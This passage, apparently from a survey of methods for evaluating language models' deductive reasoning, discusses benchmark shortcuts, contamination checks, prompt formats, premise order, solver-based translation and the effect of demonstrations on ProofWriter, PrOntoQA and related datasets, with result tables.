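| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The model trained on Rule-Priority problems scores 95.5% at depth 6 on problems sampled the same way, but only 57.3% when the sampling method changes, although the rules of logic are the same. Training on both kinds of problem didn't solve this. The resulting model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on a test set with the same mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of Label-Priority sampling that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

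Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that BERT had learned statistical features of the problems. The simplest is the number of rules. SimpleLogic rules never use "not", so adding a rule can make more adjectives provable but can't make any unprovable. Problems with many rules are therefore more likely to be labeled True. In the Rule-Priority set, True was the majority label above about 40 rules, and 92.7% of problems with 80 rules were labeled True.

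To test whether BERT used this feature, they made a version of the Rule-Priority set in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not predict the label. The original model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this version, so it had relied on the number of rules to some extent. A model trained on the balanced version did better on Label-Priority problems, scoring 68.1% at depth 6 instead of 57.3%, but most of the gap remained.

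Removing several features at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some feature are True, where p is more than half. To balance them, we keep all the False problems and only as many True ones, which leaves a share 2(1 − p) of the original problems. Ending up with as many problems as before therefore takes

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as much data. Zhang and colleagues give figures for one combination of features:

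| Problems with | Share labeled True | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, and 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per fact or rule on average | 97.5% | 20 times |
| both of these, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are minimum figures, since other combinations may be even more lopsided. Balancing even the number of rules alone takes much more data. Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing it up to 110 rules would take more than 100 times as much, so they stopped at 80, which took ten times as much. Nobody could list every such feature in advance, let alone remove them all.

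This result doesn't carry over directly to few-shot prompting. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on hundreds of thousands of problems from a single generator, whereas a prompted model sees a handful of demonstrations and can't learn from them how the label varies with the number of rules. The number of rules also shouldn't predict the label in closed-world ProofWriter, where the labels are balanced, or in PrOntoQA, where they are random. But a feature that links the query to the premises, like the phrase match that InstructGPT used, can still predict the label.

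### Shortcuts and recent large models

JustLogic has a feature of this second kind, and Chen and colleagues measured how it affected recent models. Their generator builds arguments in propositional logic and fills them with real-world sentences such as "doors are solids", combined at random. When the label is True or False, the query is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its words also appear in the premises. When the label is Uncertain, the query comes from outside the argument.

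The phrasing of the query is a second cue. The generator puts nearly all True and False queries into a frame such as "The claim that … holds true", but only 37.9% of the Uncertain ones. A simple rule that looks for overlapping words and negation phrases answers 71.8% of the test questions correctly from the text alone, compared with 33.3% by chance. With access to the generator's symbols, the rule scores 79.6%, which is higher than the scores of seven of the ten models.

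Chen and colleagues then rescored the models on the questions that the rule gets wrong:

| | All questions | True/False questions only | Questions the rule gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| Human participants | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |

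They conclude that the shortcut inflates weaker models' scores substantially and the strongest model's score very little. The inflation is real, but the table doesn't show that the models use word overlap. Most of the questions where the rule fails are True/False, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B do slightly better where the rule fails than on True/False questions in general. Both seem to lose points mainly because they no longer get credit for answering Uncertain by default. DeepSeek R1 does worse where the rule fails, but it answered only 350 questions, and the rule fails on only about 70 of them.

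### Knowledge of the world

PrOntoQA's three kinds of ontology let researchers measure the effect of background knowledge. The accuracy gap between true and invented ontologies shows how much knowledge helps, and the gap between invented and false ones shows how much it hurts when the premises contradict it. For InstructGPT, the first gap was large and the second small. On five-hop questions with the premises in reverse order, its accuracy with invented ontologies fell to chance, so testing it only with true ontologies would have greatly overestimated how well it handled long proofs.

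Newer models score well on questions with false premises, at least when the proofs are short. McGinness and Baumgartner tested leading models from 2023 to 2025 on PrOntoQA questions with false ontologies, distractors and one to three hops. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.7% when asked to reason step by step, without demonstrations. On JustLogic, Chen and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between conclusions that are true in the real world and those that are false, across five models. But their prompts told the models to ignore prior knowledge, and some demonstrations had labels that contradicted the facts, so the result may not hold for a plainer prompt.

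Believable conclusions still mislead models in other tests of validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews experiments in which models preferred plausible conclusions whether or not those conclusions followed from the premises. The bias appeared in syllogisms (short arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C") and in arguments using several rules of propositional logic.

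A 2026 competition made this bias part of the score. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in the competition, describes a test set of 960 syllogisms, balanced across four groups by whether they are valid and whether they are believable. The score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)),

where CE, the content effect, measures how much believability influences a system's answers. With a content effect of zero, the score equals the accuracy. Otherwise it is lower, so a system can't do well by accepting whatever sounds true. PrOntoQA doesn't have a score like this, but a researcher could get similar information by reporting accuracy on true and false ontologies side by side.

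Outside knowledge helps models little on ProofWriter. Chen and colleagues gave models the queries without the premises and asked them to answer from what they knew. GPT-4 got 37.0% on ProofWriter, where chance is 33.3%. On LogiQA 2.0, a set of questions from a Chinese civil service exam, it got 52.1%, where chance is 25%. Llama3-70B scored below chance on ProofWriter, at 24.7%. Its guesses may have depended on something in the wording, such as "not". Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be biased against statements that match reality, but a typical query is whether "Gary is not red", and Gary is not a real person.

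### Questions seen in training

A model may also have seen the test questions and their labels, which is called contamination. ProofWriter's fixed file is particularly exposed to this. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checked four small models for memorized benchmark text. Falcon3-3B-Instruct had a contamination score of 31.1% on ProofWriter, which the paper takes as a sign that its training data included part of the dataset. All four models scored zero on the same check with a minimally reworded version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This suggests that the check detects memory of exact wording and would miss a model that had learned the benchmark's general patterns.

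In an earlier study, *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), McGinness and Baumgartner chose PrOntoQA partly because its generator reduces this risk. But papers that reuse the 500 questions Pan and colleagues released lose this advantage, since those questions are now public too.

By 2025, leading models could describe PrOntoQA when asked, so McGinness and Baumgartner checked for contamination. They replaced every concept, property and personal name in the generator, for example "animal" with "angel", then produced new questions and retested Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small models. The small models only translated the questions into a standard form, and a logic solver did the deduction.

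| Model and method | Original names | New names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, question only | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to reason step by step | 98.7% | 100% |
| Phi4 14B with solver | 100% | 99.3% |
| Gemma3 12B with solver | 100% | 100% |
| Falcon3 10B with solver | 99.7% | 93.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose with the new names, by almost ten points when the prompt contained only the question. It should have fallen if the model had been recalling questions. It may have risen because the new premises conflicted less with what the model had learned about real animals. Only Falcon3 10B's accuracy clearly fell. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute this drop to contamination, but the model could also be worse at translating unfamiliar words. The result for a smaller Falcon3 model on ProofWriter makes contamination more plausible, although ProofWriter is a different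 benchmark.

A model trained on thousands of questions from the PrOntoQA generator would have learned its sentence patterns and the shape of its proofs, which renaming doesn't change. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about their own generator: a fresh test set prevents a model from reproducing memorized answers, but developers can still tune a model to the generator's templates.

### Checks to run before scoring a model

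Five checks catch most of these problems, and some of them don't require running the model at all.

1. Score every constant answer, separately at each depth. If "always Unknown" gets 66% at one depth and 4% at another, balance the labels before plotting accuracy against depth.

2. Remove the premises and see how many labels can still be guessed from the query. This takes two tests: prompting a language model with the query alone, and training a simple classifier on the queries. On JustLogic, GPT-4 scored 33.7% without the premises, almost exactly chance level, while a classifier trained on the words of the queries reached 63.2%. The first test looks for outside knowledge and the second for patterns left by the generator. The classifier should see only the query. When Chen and colleagues also gave it the words of the premises, its accuracy dropped to 38.4% and the problem was much less obvious.

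3. Rename every predicate and every person, using the same new names in the premises, the query and the demonstrations. It's best to rename the very questions that the model has already answered, so that nothing else changes. New names should be invented words, because real ones bring in background knowledge of their own.

4. Generate new questions after the model's training has ended. This is easy with PrOntoQA. ProofWriter is harder, because Saparov and He list its generation code as unavailable, so a researcher would have to rebuild the generator from the published description.

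5. Sample the same kind of problem in a second way and keep the prompt fixed. For a ProofWriter-style test, this could mean choosing which statements are true first and then writing rules to fit. The two sets should have similar numbers of premises, proof depths and alternative proofs. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the second set is harder to search.

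## Writing the prompt: instructions, premise order and form of response

Prompts with the same questions and demonstrations can still differ in how the instructions explain the labels, what order the premises appear in, and whether the model is asked to answer at once or reason first. The last of these often affects accuracy the most.

### Four ways to answer one question

Consider the statement "Anne is quiet" from the earlier theory about Anne, Bob and Dave. A prompt could ask for any of these responses:

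```
Direct answer
   True

Chain-of-thought
   Anne is blue, and blue people are kind, so Anne is kind.
   Kind people are young, so Anne is young.
   Anne is big and young, so Anne is quiet. True

Steps partly in symbols
   KB = {Anne is blue, Anne is big}
   F(KB(Anne is blue), Rule 1) => Anne is kind
   KB = {Anne is blue, Anne is big, Anne is kind}
   F(KB(Anne is kind), Rule 2) => Anne is young
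   KB = {Anne is blue, Anne is big, Anne is kind, Anne is young}
   F(KB(Anne is big, Anne is young), Rule 4) => Anne is quiet
   Validate(Anne is quiet) = True

Translation for a solver (unused premises left out)
   blue(anne)      big(anne)
   ∀x (blue(x) → kind(x))
   ∀x (kind(x) → young(x))
   ∀x (big(x) ∧ young(x) → quiet(x))
   Query: quiet(anne)
```

To answer directly, the model has to find the whole proof without writing any of it down. If it can't, it guesses, and a lucky guess gets the same score as a solved question.

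With chain-of-thought, the model can build on conclusions it has already written, but it still has to pick the next rule and decide when to stop. Recent models often stop too early. *Prove What You Can* asked five models from 2025 and 2026 for a list of proof steps followed by a label. On ProofWriter questions whose answer was True or False, they wrongly answered Uncertain 18.7% of the time and gave the opposite label 0.1% of the time. In one case, Grok 4.3 had to judge whether Bob is green, and it correctly derived that Bob is smart, then stopped and answered that no premise connected Bob to being green. Four more steps would have shown that he is not green. Such failures occurred on 2% of one-hop questions and about 25% of questions with three to five hops.

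Nguyen and colleagues found other problems in chain-of-thought from Qwen3-8B, a small model. It invented rules, applied rules whose conditions weren't met, got stuck in loops and kept deriving facts without reaching an answer. Their partly symbolic notation, the third form above, is meant to prevent this. KB, for "knowledge base", lists the facts established so far, and F applies a numbered rule to some of them. The model adds a fact to the list only if it isn't there already, which helps it avoid loops. But no program runs F, so the model still makes every inference itself and can write a false conclusion after the arrow.

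In the fourth form, the model only translates the premises and the query into logic, and a solver searches for a proof. The solver's inferences are exact, so the score mainly measures translation. Some translations fail because the solver can't run them. Others run but don't mean the same as the English, for example because the model has given one property two names.

### Comparisons with the model and questions held fixed

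Nguyen and colleagues compared the first three forms on the standard samples of 600 ProofWriter and 500 PrOntoQA questions, with a few demonstrations in each prompt:

| Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Partly symbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ProofWriter | 36.8% | 44.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PrOntoQA | 51.8% | 74.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ProofWriter | 60.0% | 57.8% | 78.7% |
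| Qwen3-8B | PrOntoQA | 80.8% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | ProofWriter | 46.5% | 62.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | PrOntoQA | 77.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |

Chain-of-thought helped all three models a lot on PrOntoQA, where each question has a single line of proof. On ProofWriter it did not help Qwen3-8B, which answered 13 fewer of the 600 questions correctly. The symbolic form then added 14 to 24 points on ProofWriter. For Qwen3-8B, most of this gain came from Uncertain questions that it had previously labeled True or False.

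It isn't clear that the symbols themselves caused the improvement, because the symbolic demonstrations also show a search method: starting with the facts about the person or thing in the question, applying every rule that fits, and repeating. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether ordinary English steps that followed the same method would have done as well.

*Prove What You Can* compared direct answers, chain-of-thought and translation on 225 open-world ProofWriter questions. All three prompts used the same one-shot problem, about whether a man named Tom uses a certain zip code. The table also includes Logic-LM, the 2023 translation system from Pan and colleagues, which kept its own demonstrations:

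| Model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Translation and solver | Logic-LM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.8% | 87.1% | 95.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.4% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.3% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83.6% | 85.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 92.9% | 93.8% | 98.2% | 85.8% |

Asking for reasoning changed four models' scores by less than three points, or at most six questions, probably because these models ran with their reasoning mode on throughout. Even when the prompt asked only for a label, they could reason at length before giving it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which ran on its provider's default setting, gained almost 20 points from chain-of-thought. It probably does little reasoning unless asked. On PrOntoQA, Gemini likewise rose from 76% to 98%, while the other four scored at least 99.5% either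 way.

For a reasoning model, the reasoning setting matters much more than whether the prompt asks for a direct answer or chain-of-thought, so a paper that reports the prompt but not the setting omits the more important detail.

### What a solver's score measures

Translation gave the best result for every model in the table, and all five reached 100% on PrOntoQA with it. The solver in *Prove What You Can* tries to prove the statement and then its negation. It labels the statement True if only the first proof succeeds, False if only the second does, and Uncertain otherwise. On ProofWriter, the system's True and False answers were all correct, and its only mistakes were labeling provable or refutable statements Uncertain.

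If the model mistranslates even one rule that the proof needs, the solver finds no proof and the answer becomes Uncertain. The same mistake still gives the right answer when the correct label is Uncertain. A system whose translations never led to any proof would score 33% on a balanced set, so some correct Uncertain answers may result from bad translations.

A mistranslation can also create a contradiction, from which any statement follows. This happened mainly on ProverQA, a benchmark with longer proofs and more natural English. Its generator uses "either … or" to mean one or the other but not both, and some models translated it as allowing both. Other ProverQA questions leave out an obvious premise, so a literal translation blocks the proof. One question has a rule about snakes and several facts about a creature named Forest, but doesn't state that Forest is a snake. Translation averaged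 71.5% on ProverQA, compared with 97.2% on ProofWriter, whose short template sentences are easy to put into logic.

Translating problems into formulas for a solver did not always work well, even on easy benchmarks. Ni and colleagues report that Logic-LM with GPT-4 scored 79.0% on ProofWriter and 83.0% on PrOntoQA when it had to rely on its solver. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 98.8% on PrOntoQA with ordinary chain-of-thought, so handing the logic to a solver lowered accuracy there. Ni and colleagues' own basic translation prompt, also with GPT-4, scored 97.7% on ProofWriter and 94.9% on PrOntoQA. The scores rose to 98.3% and 99.6% when the model first drafted a plan in English, listing the entities and how each sentence should become a formula.

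Both systems run their translations on the same kind of solver, so the solver can't account for the difference. The difference must come from the prompt, the version of GPT-4 or the method for repairing programs that don't run. The last two columns of the table above differ by a similar amount, 12 to 20 points, with the same model and questions, but there the solvers differ as well. A low score for "language model plus solver" may therefore reflect only a poor translation prompt.

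### What the instructions leave out

Instructions on these benchmarks are usually short, and they differ on points that could change an answer. These are the chain-of-thought prompts from three recent papers for open-world ProofWriter:

| | *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* | *Prove What You Can* | Nguyen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third label | "Uncertain", not defined | "Uncertain", defined as neither the statement nor its negation following from the premises | "Uncertain", not defined |
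| Outside knowledge | not mentioned | forbidden, except for ordinary language understanding | not mentioned |
| Limit on steps | 25, then a best judgement | none, but asks for short reasoning | none |
| Where the label goes | last line, after "Truth value:" | a JSON field after the reasoning | a JSON field after the reasoning |

(JSON is a standard text format with named fields.)

Without a definition, "Uncertain" could mean that the premises don't settle the matter or that the model has low confidence in its answer. A model that fails to follow a long proof may have low confidence even when the correct label is True. A definition doesn't solve the problem, though. The models in *Prove What You Can* were given one and still gave no definite answer to almost a fifth of the ProofWriter questions that had a definite answer.

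The 25-step limit makes this ambiguity worse. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* introduced it to stop models from rambling, and it is far more than any ProofWriter proof needs. But to show that a statement is Uncertain, a model has to rule out every route to the statement and to its negation. A ProofWriter theory can have four people with seven attributes each, or 28 possible facts, so a model that works through all of them could run out of steps. It then has to give its "best judgement", and "Uncertain" is an obvious choice for a model that hasn't finished.

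Telling the model not to use outside knowledge matters little for problems about invented creatures such as wumpuses, but more for realistic text. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, Nguyen and colleagues found that chain-of-thought responses used facts missing from the premises, such as that the tennis player Djokovic is famous. They think this is why ordinary chain-of-thought scored higher on FOLIO than their symbolic form, 74.0% to 65.2% with Qwen3-14B.

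Even an explicit ban on using outside knowledge would leave hard cases. In one FOLIO problem from *Prove What You Can*, Beijing is in northern China according to the premises, and the question is whether it is in southern China. The model answered False, but the official label is Uncertain because the premises don't rule out a city being in both. The model was given the paper's prompt for proof steps, which doesn't mention outside knowledge. The chain-of-thought prompt bans it but makes an exception for "ordinary language understanding", which could cover the difference between north and south, so the ban might not have prevented this answer.

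### Small changes of format

A response may not count if its format is wrong. When *Prove What You Can* ran Logic-LM's original 2023 prompts on current models, the models often solved the problem themselves or added explanations, and Logic-LM's software couldn't read the result. A few extra lines at the end of the prompt fixed this, such as "Do not explain your reasoning" and an exact list of section headers. Without them, Logic-LM's scores would have measured whether the models followed the 2023 format.

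A strict format can also interfere with reasoning, partly because it may lead the model to fill in the answer before it has reasoned. To guard against this, *Prove What You Can* put a free-text reasoning field at the start of each part of its format, which also included goals, numbered steps and a list of supporting premises for each step. Models' labels in this format were about as accurate as with plain chain-of-thought, and only 34 of 4,085 responses needed correction. Current models seem to handle a complicated format well as long as the reasoning comes first.

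### Telling a model how to search

Automated theorem provers use well-tested strategies for finding proofs. In *Steamroller Problems*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) tried teaching three of these strategies to language models through the prompt.

Bottom-up reasoning begins with the facts and applies rules until it reaches the query. For the cat Fae, it goes from "cat" to "carnivore" to "not herbivorous". Top-down reasoning begins with the query and works back through what would prove it. Fae is not herbivorous if she is a carnivore, and she is a carnivore if she is a cat, which is one of the premises. The third strategy, magic set transformation, works backwards from the query to find the relevant premises, then reasons forwards using only those.

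McGinness and Baumgartner tested models from December 2023 on PrOntoQA questions with false ontologies, distractors and one to three hops, and later repeated the experiment with models from August 2024. The table gives accuracy over about 300 questions, with the average response length in brackets, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Prompt | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
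| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 83% (2) | 93% (300) | 83% (316) | 73% (88) |
| Reason step by step | 75% (123) | 93% (430) | 84% (412) | 86% (271) |
| Reason step by step, one example | 94% (92) | 93% (397) | 85% (255) | 92% (206) |
| Bottom-up, one example | 95% (311) | 95% (707) | 97% (455) | 98% (423) |
| Top-down, one example | 99% (250) | 95% (437) | 95% (418) | 93% (386) |
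| Magic set, one example | 94% (371) | 90% (597) | 94% (494) | 91% (445) |

In the first row, GPT-4 replied with a single word, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus wrote hundreds of tokens without being asked. Telling those two to reason step by step added almost nothing because they were already doing it.

McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that reasoning ability had stalled, and that the apparent progress since GPT-4 came from models that now reason by default. The table only partly supports this. GPT-4 already scored 94% to 99% with an example, so these questions left newer models little room to improve. The strategy prompts also helped some models. Each strategy prompt includes a solved example, so its results should be compared with the third row. Claude 3 Opus improved from 85% to 97% with the bottom-up prompt, a gain too large to be due to chance.

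Smaller differences in the GPT-4 column are less reliable, because McGinness and Baumgartner tried between two and ten wordings for each condition and kept the most accurate. If ten wordings all had a true accuracy of 90% and each was tested on 300 new questions, the best would score about 93% on average by luck alone. This bias shouldn't affect the 2024 models if the wordings stayed the same, since those models' results weren't used to choose them.

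Strategy prompts are less useful for reasoning models on questions this easy. In the contamination test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect when asked only to reason step by step.

### The order of the premises

The order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them, but it can greatly affect accuracy. When InstructGPT fell to chance in 2022 on the five-hop questions about invented concepts mentioned earlier, the premises were in the reverse order of the proof, which PrOntoQA calls "top-down". According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Xinyun Chen and others later reported drops of more than 30% when premises departed from proof order.

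A likely cause is that language models process text from left to right. If "Alex is a wumpus" comes first and "Every wumpus is a tumpus" second, the model can connect them as it reads the second sentence, and the next rule it needs always comes shortly after. In reverse order, the model reads each rule before it has a fact to apply the rule to, so it has to search backwards through the prompt for every step.

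But proof order is not always best. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two-premise arguments with general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". On the simplest arguments, models typically did better with the specific premise ("Tweety is a bird") first when they had no demonstrations, but often did better with the general premise first when they had them. On another form of argument, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, on questions that tend to lead people into fallacies, most models committed fewer fallacies when the order of the premises was reversed.

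The evidence on newer models is mixed. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions of a queue, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked which of two people was ahead. Shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for GPT-5.

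This doesn't show that order has stopped mattering. Jiang and Zhai compared one random order with another, not proof order with its reverse. They also asked only about the first and last people in the queue. A model can answer those questions from a single premise, without following the chain, because the person at the front is never behind anyone.

More reasoning seems to reduce the effect of presentation. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 each problem in two versions, with the premises reshuffled and partly reworded in the second. With reasoning off, it scored 77.1% on the first version and 82.6% on the second. At high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% and 99.4% on queues of up to 1,024 people. But in a separate test with 2,048 people, also at high effort, it scored 94.0% on one version and 65.0% on the other.

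Other reasoning models remain sensitive to order on harder problems. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a set of logical conditions could all be true together. Shuffling the conditions significantly changed accuracy for every type of problem, and raised it for one. The paper suggests that the original order had grouped related conditions misleadingly. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence from mathematics that models can represent different orders differently and still answer correctly.

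These results don't show which order will suit a given model, so testing each question in several random orders and reporting the spread is safer than relying on one order.

### Why published scores disagree

Some differences between papers' scores are unrelated to the models. For example, Ni and colleagues list GPT-4 at 91.0% on PrOntoQA, which differs from Pan and colleagues' score, as noted earlier. Nguyen and colleagues also list 91.0% and credit it to the 2024 paper on DetermLR, another prompting method. That paper reports 67.4% for GPT-4 on ProofWriter, but Ni and colleagues give Pan and colleagues' ProofWriter figure instead, so their GPT-4 row seems to combine numbers from two experiments with different prompts.

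Llama-3.1-8B is a more instructive case because two teams ran it themselves. Both used chain-of-thought with demonstrations and had the model always choose its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the difference between their results.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter questions | 600, from the set with up to five hops | 500, from the three-hop set |
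| Demonstrations | a few | three, one for each label |
| ProofWriter instructions | lists the options | asks for "classical deductive reasoning", at most 25 steps, then a best judgement |
| Response | JSON | free text with the label on the last line |
| ProofWriter accuracy | 44.8% | 63.7% |
| PrOntoQA accuracy, five hops | 74.0% | 72.4% |

Proof length probably explains little of the 19-point gap on ProofWriter. The 600 questions are likely spread over depths zero to five, so the provable ones would need only two or three hops on average.

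The form of the response is also an unlikely cause, because it differed between the teams on PrOntoQA too, where their scores are less than two points apart. The remaining candidates are the third label and the step limit, which are specific to the ProofWriter tests. One team showed the model a solved example of an Uncertain question and required a label after 25 steps. Both could greatly help a small model that tends to ramble or misuse "Uncertain". The demonstrations probably account for much of the difference, because without them the second team's ProofWriter score was only 50.7%, while its PrOntoQA score barely changed.

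## How many demonstrations to give

Adding demonstrations to a prompt can raise accuracy without improving a model's reasoning. Demonstrations can change the format of the model's answers, its bias towards one label, how it interprets the task, or the inference itself, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these effects. The number of demonstrations a model needs depends partly on which of these needs to improve.

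### Four sources of a gain

Better formatting is the easiest source of accuracy gains to overlook. Suppose a scoring program can find a label in 80% of a model's zero-shot responses, and 90% of those labels are correct. Accuracy is then 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. If demonstrations let the program find a label in 99% of responses, and 90% of the labels are still correct, accuracy rises 17 points to 89% even though the model's logic is no better.

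More generally, let r be the share of readable responses and a the accuracy among them, with the subscript 0 for zero-shot and 1 for few-shot. The change in accuracy splits into two parts:

r₁a₁ − r₀a₀ = (r₁ − r₀)a₀ + r₁(a₁ − a₀)

The first part comes from format and the second from better or worse answers. The split is only approximate, because it assumes that the unreadable responses would have been as accurate as the readable ones. This assumption fails if the model loses the format mainly on hard questions.

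Demonstrations can also change which label a model gives when it can't find a proof. The imaginary model described earlier, which solves half of the True/False questions and otherwise answers Unknown, scores 67% when the labels are balanced. If it guessed True or False whenever it couldn't find a proof, it would find the same proofs but score 50%, so demonstrations that got it to answer Unknown instead of guessing would add 17 points.

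Demonstrations help a model understand the task most when the instructions leave something out. For example, a demonstration that labels an unprovable statement False conveys the closed-world assumption, which is missing from some ProofWriter prompts. An extra sentence in the instructions might convey it just as well. A demonstration can also improve the inference itself by showing a way to search for a proof, such as starting from the facts and applying every rule that fits.

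### Taking real gains apart

Wysocka, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *SylloBio-NLI* to separate the effect of demonstrations on response format from their other effects. They gave eight open models short arguments about genes, with and without demonstrations, and asked whether the conclusion followed. In a typical argument, the premises are that a gene belongs to one biological pathway and that every member of that pathway belongs to a larger one. Chance accuracy is 50%. The table shows six of the models. Accuracy among readable responses is overall accuracy divided by the share of responses that were readable.

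| Model | Readable, zero-shot → few-shot | Accuracy, zero-shot → few-shot | Accuracy among readable responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 68% | 0% → 35% | too few → 51% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14% → 1% | 11% → 0% | 79% → too few |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90% → 76% | 47% → 45% | 52% → 59% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 63% → 91% | 52% → 61% | 83% → 67% |
| Gemma-7b | 79% → 100% | 42% → 60% | 53% → 60% |
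| Gemma-7b-it | 100% → 97% | 64% → 63% | 64% → 65% |

Llama-3-8B gained 35 points, the most of any model, but its readable answers were no more accurate than a coin flip. The demonstrations taught it to put its answers in the right form and apparently nothing else. By contrast, the instruction-tuned version almost stopped giving readable answers.

Mixtral's accuracy rose by nine points even though a smaller share of its readable answers were correct. If its earlier correct answers stayed correct, only about a third of the newly readable ones were right, so it had probably been failing to follow the answer format on questions it couldn't solve.

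Both Gemma models show label leaning. With demonstrations, Gemma-7b accepted every valid argument, but its 60% accuracy implies that it also accepted about four in five invalid ones. Gemma-7b-it's accuracy hardly changed, but the share of valid arguments it accepted fell from 71% to 46%. The demonstrations had made it much more inclined to answer False, which we couldn't have seen from accuracy alone.

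Accuracy can also rise while the output format gets worse. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) asked models to prove statements from ontologies written in OWL, a formal language for describing concepts. The models had to list the premises they used, simplify them and derive the conclusion step by step, and a program checked every step. On SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, one solved example reportedly raised Qwen3-32B's share of correct derivations from 3.82% to 61.95%, though fewer of its outputs were readable.

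The rise is smaller than it looks. Yang and colleagues say these figures count unreadable output as failure, but their results table lists 61.95% as the score among readable outputs, and only 29.71% of outputs were readable. Correct derivations therefore made up about 18% of all responses. That is still almost five times the zero-shot figure, and format can't explain the increase. The example may have improved the model's inference or shown it how much detail the checker expected. The model may have failed to keep to the format because it reached the limit of 5,000 tokens per response.

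Written instructions helped even more. When the prompt contained five rules of inference as well as the example, 74% of Qwen3-32B's responses were readable and about 53% of all responses contained a correct derivation.

### The customary counts

Eight demonstrations is the traditional number for PrOntoQA. Saparov and He used eight, as Wei and colleagues had in most of their chain-of-thought prompts. Saparov and He generated a new set for every test question, so no single unusually good or bad set could affect all 400 questions in a condition.

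Eight demonstrations was also close to the most that some models' context windows could hold in 2022. In the three-hop experiments with invented concepts, four of the 400 prompts were too long for every model except the main version of InstructGPT, so Saparov and He left those questions out.

ProofWriter has no customary number of demonstrations. Its creators trained models on the dataset instead of prompting them, and the later papers discussed above used between zero and three demonstrations. Even for PrOntoQA, Pan and colleagues used only two, so readers need to know the number as well as the label "few-shot".

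### Studies that vary the count

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LogiNumSynth*, ran a sweep on a task related to ProofWriter. Their generator writes facts and rules in English, but the rules involve arithmetic and the answer is a number, so a model gains little from guessing. They made four sets of 500 questions, combining easy or hard logic with easy or hard arithmetic, and tested six models with zero to five demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets:

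| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-3B | 15.5% | 17.1% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 14.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 26.3% | 21.2% | 22.9% | 25.4% | 24.4% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 38.0% | 47.3% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 80.7% | 81.1% |
| Phi4 | 55.8% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 52.9% | 54.1% | 50.9% |
| Phi4-reasoning-plus | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 84.1% | 83.9% | 83.8% |

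No model improves steadily as demonstrations are added. Comparing only zero and one demonstration would suggest that demonstrations badly hurt Qwen3-8B, while comparing only zero and three would show no effect.

The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. With five demonstrations, Qwen3-8B rose from 60.8% to 81.6% on easy logic with hard arithmetic, but fell from 31.4% to 12.8% on hard logic with easy arithmetic.

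These results probably understate how much demonstrations can help models follow the required format, because the zero-shot prompt already showed that format in a sample summary with numbered steps and a boxed answer.

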